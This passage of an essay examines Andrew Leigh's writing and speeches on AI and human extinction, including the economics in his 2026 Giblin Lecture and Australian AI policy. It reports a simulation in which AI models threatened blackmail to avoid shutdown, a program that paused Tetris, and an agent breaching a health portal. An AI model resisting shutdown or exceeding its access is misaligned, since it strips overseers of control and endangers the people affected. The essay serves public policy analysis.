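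Leigh and Singer had both already published their views. Leigh had told Carroll that future lives matter as much as present ones and that trillions of them are at stake, and had agreed with the philosopher William MacAskill that favouring the present is a prejudice comparable to racism. Singer (2021), in *The hinge of history*, accepted that this century might decide whether intelligent life spreads through the galaxy. But he worried that present suffering would seem almost insignificant compared with trillions of lives, and that nearly any act that improves humanity's odds would seem justified. He recalled that Marx never imagined the terror that later regimes would carry out in the name of his vision. Singer therefore preferred ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now or soon, and thought that relieving poverty and educating people were about as likely to reduce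 that risk as almost anything else.

Leigh and Singer are closer in practice than in theory. Most of Leigh's proposals meet Singer's test because disease surveillance, cleaner energy and fewer warheads all help people alive today. Singer's claim for poverty relief is harder to accept. More schooling may well make societies wiser, but it is no substitute for screening DNA orders, and Leigh often points out that the best charities can achieve a hundred or a thousand times as much as the worst.

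If Ord's estimate is right, Leigh's case hardly depends on counting future generations. An annual risk of 0.18% would mean an average of about 14 million deaths a year among people already alive if such a catastrophe killed everyone, and that is reason enough to spend heavily on prevention. If the true risk is a thousand times smaller, the average falls to 14,000, and the weight given to future generations matters a great deal.

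### From the page to the chamber

The book shows that Leigh understood the subject before he became a minister and was willing to express unfashionable worries about AI publicly. It is weaker evidence of what he would do about them in parliament, because he wrote it largely for American readers, about elections he can't vote in. He also writes a book every year or two, and his next ones were about sport and the history of economics.

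Bob Douglas, a retired epidemiologist, wrote in The Canberra Times that he hoped Leigh's presence on the opposition front bench would get the issue seriously discussed in the 2022 election campaign. But as shadow assistant minister for Treasury and charities, Leigh did not set his party's campaign themes, and his book did not commit him or the party to any vote. When Carroll asked that March whether any bills before parliament would restrict dangerous biological research, Leigh said no, and that he hoped codes of practice and legislation would come "in the coming years".

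## His speeches as a minister on AI and human extinction, 2023 to 2026

For his first few years as an assistant minister, Leigh mostly spoke about AI as a competition problem. In a speech in Sydney on 20 September 2023, published by the Australian Treasury as *Competition and Artificial Intelligence*, he said his remit was "not to consider AI in its full breadth" and asked only what it would do to markets. He worried that a few companies would dominate because they had the expensive chips, the private data, the most users to learn from and staff whose contracts stopped them joining rivals. He also worried that these companies might open their systems to attract outside developers, then close them once the developers depended on them. He cited a seven-country survey in which one person in ten had been the target of an AI voice scam. In an interview with the United States Studies Centre later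 that year, he said he wanted regulation to stay flexible because the industry was so young.

Leigh still held the larger worry. According to Capital Brief's *AI poses a 'catastrophic risk' but could also make us wealthier*, he wrote in his 2024 history of economics that AI could present a "catastrophic risk to humanity", at least in the long run, and could also raise wages. In the book, however, he speaks only for himself.

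### The Giblin Lecture

Leigh's fullest statement on extinction as a minister is the Giblin Lecture he gave at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He thanked Toby Ord, Peter Singer and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister who handles AI policy, for comments on drafts.

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who have no say in the decision that causes it, such as factory smoke drifting over the neighbours. Leigh applies the idea to extinction because most of the people with a stake in preventing it do not exist yet. They cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. He admits that this depends on the ethical view that the world loses something if people with good lives never come to exist. On the rival view, extinction is terrible only for the people it kills. Leigh rejects that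 view mainly by pointing to what people already care about, such as being good ancestors. A philosopher would want more, but Leigh also has an argument that doesn't depend on future people.

He starts with a standard way of adding up welfare over time:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here W is total welfare, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. Consumption at time t is c_t, the wellbeing people get from it is u(c_t), and ρ is the discount rate on later wellbeing. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers c_t for a few years, but extinction sets every later term to zero.

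If wellbeing stays at the same level u every year and the annual risk of extinction is a constant h, the formula simplifies to W = u/(ρ + h). Ord's one in six is equivalent to an annual risk of 0.18%. With a discount rate ρ of 5%, W is then 19.3u, against 20u if there were no risk, so the risk reduces the value of the future by only 3.5%. With a discount rate of 0.1%, W is 357u against 1,000u, a loss of 64%. Whether the equation makes extinction a priority therefore depends almost entirely on the discount rate, which is why Leigh argues, as he did in his 2021 book, that the usual 3% to 5% makes no sense for human lives.

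For anyone who prefers the usual rate, he turns to the economist Charles Jones, who bases his estimates on what people now alive would pay to avoid dying. If someone would pay $5,000 to remove a one in 1,000 chance of death, economists say that person values a "statistical life" at $5 million, roughly the figure Australian officials use. The same person should pay about $9,000 a year, or around 9% of Australia's output per head, to remove a 0.18% risk. Jones looks only at AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In his main version, the figure is above 8%. But the $9,000 assumes that the money would actually remove the risk, and nobody knows how to spend money to achieve a given reduction in the risk from AI.

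### Why nobody pays for survival

Societies spend oddly little on survival if it is worth so much. Leigh expresses the problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort put into reducing the risk, MSB is the benefit of a little more effort to everyone, and MPB is the benefit to whoever pays for it. Australia has about a third of 1% of the world's people. If it paid for a safety measure worth $300 million to the world, Australians would get about $1 million of that benefit. A government that counted only the benefit to its own citizens would refuse to spend more than $1 million and would hope that somebody else paid.

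He then splits the probability of extinction, π, into two influences. It rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the capacity to defend against it. More mitigation works through both:

dπ/dM = (∂π/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂π/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

Each bracket shows how a small change in one quantity affects another. Mitigation should reduce A and increase D, so both products are negative and the risk falls. The published text gives ∂D/∂M a negative sign, which must be a misprint, because it would mean that mitigation reduces defences. For AI, A includes more powerful and more independent models, and D includes safety research, testing and institutions willing to delay a release.

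Leigh complains that companies can sell capability, while much of the benefit from safety work goes to rivals and to people not yet born. He says we are often better at inventing "the rifle than the gun safe". The distinction is useful, but a government that tried to subsidise safety work and tax capability work would soon have trouble telling them apart. Leigh concedes a similar problem in biology, where better modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens.

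He adds that the true risk may be higher than the estimate, because insurers have long records showing that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, and no such records exist for extinction. But without records, the estimate could also be too high. His better point is that nobody gets a second try if it is too low.

### Ord's one in six

Early in the lecture, Leigh defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "no survivors, no recovery, no second act". In the next sentence he says that Ord puts the odds of "such a catastrophe" at one in six. But Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that people could survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower. Leigh later describes the figure correctly, as a 17% chance of an existential catastrophe. Ord commented on a draft, but the error was not corrected.

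The distinction between extinction and permanent tyranny matters somewhat for the economics. Under a permanent tyranny, S_t remains 1 and people's wellbeing falls instead, so the loss depends on how bad their lives are. The willingness-to-pay argument counts deaths, and a tyranny might cause comparatively few. Leigh says a disaster short of extinction could belong in the same category if it permanently ruled out recovery. If extinction made up only half of Ord's total, the odds of it would still be one in twelve.

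### Artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics

Leigh follows Ord in ranking AI first and engineered pandemics second, and attributes around three-quarters of all existential risk to the two together. His account of how AI could go wrong is close to the one in his 2021 book, which used the example of a program that paused Tetris, but he now has better evidence. In a simulation run by Anthropic, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. Most other leading models did the same in most trials. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke blackmail, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it does show that a model can resist shutdown without being programmed to.

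Leigh's main evidence on the odds is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 published AI researchers. The median answer for the chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Leigh says that up to 51% gave more than 10%. He must mean 10% or more, because if a majority had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common among people who build these systems, but poor evidence about the true odds, because a change of wording doubled the median and being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone a skilled forecaster.

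His most concrete proposal is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. The median respondent in the same survey gave an even chance of an "intelligence explosion" after machines reach human level, with technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. Leigh wants measures that slow this loop or scrutinise it more closely, even if they hold back some progress. He does not suggest who would enforce these measures or what would breach them. An AI company whose programmers use AI to write code is already using AI to build AI, so a workable limit would need a threshold, perhaps on how much research can go ahead without human review.

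He also backs "wise AI", an idea from Samuel Johnson and colleagues. A wise system would recognise the limits of its knowledge, take account of context and weigh other points of view, so it would be less likely to persist with a badly chosen goal. This is an appealing aim for researchers, but it would be hard to write into law, because a regulator would need a way to tell whether a system recognises its limits or has only learned to sound humble.

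Leigh argues that natural pathogens rarely combine high lethality with rapid spread, but that an engineered one might. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it but spreads poorly between people, while one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. He cites a count of 33 biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total, and concludes that terrorists have lacked the capability rather than the will. Language models could now give them the knowledge, and biological design software could help with the engineering. The small number of attacks could equally mean that very few people want to carry them out, which would be more reassuring, although one capable group might be enough to cause a pandemic.

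Leigh proposes screening DNA orders, tightening laboratory security, monitoring wastewater for unknown pathogens, developing vaccines that can be adapted quickly, and imposing stronger penalties on states that develop biological weapons. These measures look easier to defend than his AI proposals because most would also help against natural outbreaks.

### An advantage nobody could overcome

Leigh is also worried about an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. He said that a government or company with machine intelligence far beyond the human level could gain such an advantage that competition, diplomacy and political correction would "cease to work". Recursive self-improvement makes this plausible. Normally, rivals can copy a leading company, and other states can form alliances against a powerful one. But if the leader's AI speeds up its own research, the gap could grow faster than anyone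 can respond. Leigh borrows an image from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a new country of 50 million geniuses who each work ten times as fast as humans do. National security agencies would treat such a country as a grave threat even if it was friendly.

Leigh connects this danger to monopoly, a longstanding concern of his as competition minister. Economists worry about monopoly because concentrated power can distort markets, and superintelligence could concentrate power to an extreme degree. The remedy is less obvious, because better alignment could make this particular danger worse. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is what a would-be dictator needs. Leigh notes that aligning a system with someone's instructions is different from aligning it with people's interests, but he does not say whose interests should win or who would decide.

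### Two public appearances

On the morning of the lecture, Leigh went on ABC radio in Hobart. In the Australian Treasury's transcript, *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), Goddard asked whether it was a contradiction to lecture on existential threats when the government was approving so many gas projects that it could no longer meet its climate targets. Leigh replied that this was Australia's most ambitious government on climate, and that renewables would rise from a third of the electricity grid at the start of the decade to four-fifths by the end. He then said that his talk was about "species-ending outcomes", and moved on to AI and bioterrorism.

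He did not mention gas. His distinction is fair, since Ord puts the risk from climate change at only one in 1,000, but Leigh had included climate change among the existential risks in his own book. His figure was also about Australia's grid, and most of Australia's gas goes overseas. An assistant minister could hardly have criticised the approvals on air, so his answer is weak evidence of his private view. Hull wrote in a July Canberra Times column, *Weakness of economics of extinction*, that burning fossil fuels "may well result in the extinction of us all". That goes well beyond the evidence, though Hull was right that Leigh's arguments about free-riding and neglected future generations also apply to carbon.

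Leigh also told Goddard that AI researchers typically put the chance of superintelligence ending the world at around 5%, and that he would not board a plane with those odds of crashing. He wanted to "build the guardrails before you build the highway". The survey question behind the 5% figure included disempowerment, which people might survive, so Leigh repeated the mistake he made with Ord's number.

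On 7 October he spoke at the National Press Club in Canberra. The club advertised the event, which he shared with a Franciscan philosopher, as a forum on AI ethics (National Press Club of Australia, *Father Paolo Benanti and The Hon Dr Andrew Leigh MP*, 2026). In his short speech, *What Should AI Love?* (2026), Leigh mostly discussed human wellbeing. He described a man with motor neurone disease who got his voice back through a brain implant, and young Australians who would sometimes rather talk to a chatbot than go out with friends. He mentioned extinction in one sentence, saying that some of the people building the most advanced models now warn that rogue superintelligence could end humanity. He was more cautious than in the lecture, because he attributed this view to others and did not estimate the probability.

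He finished by saying that, at the current pace, AI systems in 2030 will be "one hundred times as capable" as today's. He had earlier cited a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, or 46 months, so counting from October 2026 it would arrive in August 2030, which matches his date. But METR measures how long a task, usually in software, would take a skilled person if a model can complete it about half the time. A hundredfold rise would take a model from ten-hour tasks to 1,000-hour ones, about six months of full-time work. That would be an enormous change, but it wouldn't make a model a hundred times better at comforting a patient or designing a drug, and no agreed scale exists for general capability. The date could easily be wrong too, because METR has found faster doubling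 since 2024, nearer to every four months, and at that rate the hundredfold rise would arrive in early 2029.

### What the government was doing

When Leigh spoke about guardrails in Hobart, his government had recently abandoned a plan to make them mandatory. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), released that December, ruled out both a standalone AI law and the compulsory rules that ministers had earlier proposed for high-risk uses, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, leaves each regulator to deal with AI in its own field under existing laws. In *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, a preview of the lecture for the news agency AAP, De Silva reported that Leigh had been among the senior Labor figures who wanted light-touch regulation of AI.

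In the Australian Treasury's *Competition policy for invisible agents* (2026), a speech given on 17 June about AI that shops on people's behalf, Leigh preferred existing laws where they fit and warned that safety rules can become "a gift to incumbency" if only large firms can afford to comply. He could consistently want light rules for shopping software and strict ones for systems that might kill everyone, but he has not said publicly where he would draw the line.

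The plan did create an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise regulators, though it has no power to regulate. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall 2026) gives its budget as A$29.4 million over four years, compared with about A$460 million for its British counterpart. (Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* gives A$29.9 million.) The Australian budget is a little over A$7 million a year. One per cent of Australia's GDP, the share that Jones can justify spending without counting future generations, is more than 3,000 times as much. One institute would not be expected to spend all of that, but the gap suggests that the budget is far below what the economics in the lecture would justify.

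Charlton described the institute's work in mid-July at a conference in Sydney. In *AI Safety Forum*, he said the defining question was whether humans remain in control of what AI does, and put misalignment "above all" other risks from advanced AI. He cited the same blackmail experiment as Leigh, saying the model had chosen blackmail in 96% of trials, and argued for addressing such behaviour while it was "still confined to the testing lab". By then an OpenAI agent had breached the health portal, though the public did not yet know. Charlton's examples of what could go wrong were welfare claims and the power grid, and he did not talk about extinction. The government had accepted the mechanism that worries Leigh but described much smaller consequences.

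That same week the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech on AI. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, describes this as an attempt to take control of an argument inside Labor, where some wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions and others wanted to rein them in. On 10 November, Albanese went further in response to the breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that companies will have to accept independent checks of their most advanced models. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, reports that they will also face requirements for risk assessments, security controls and incident reports. There are six duties, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has set no date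 for the legislation.

The table compares these policies with the main proposals in the lecture.

| Leigh's proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Partly policy: the institute tests advanced models, and independent evaluation is one of the planned duties |
| Alignment research | Policy: the national science agency, CSIRO, leads a project with the institute's support |
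| Cooperation between national safety institutes | Policy: Australia signed agreements with Britain and Canada in May |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | His own suggestion; not among the duties that White lists |
| "Wise AI" | His own suggestion, though the CSIRO project overlaps with it |
| DNA screening and other biosecurity measures | Options he raised for governments generally; Charlton names biological risk as a concern but announced no such measures |
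| Asking how each new technology changes the risk of extinction | His own suggestion |

Limits on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest of these for Australia to impose, because the leading developers are all overseas. In his June speech Leigh called Australia a "user economy" in AI. Australia could make such limits a condition of doing business there, but a company might leave. Asking how a new technology affects the risk of extinction would be much easier, because Treasury, Leigh's department, could add the question to its policy advice without a new law.
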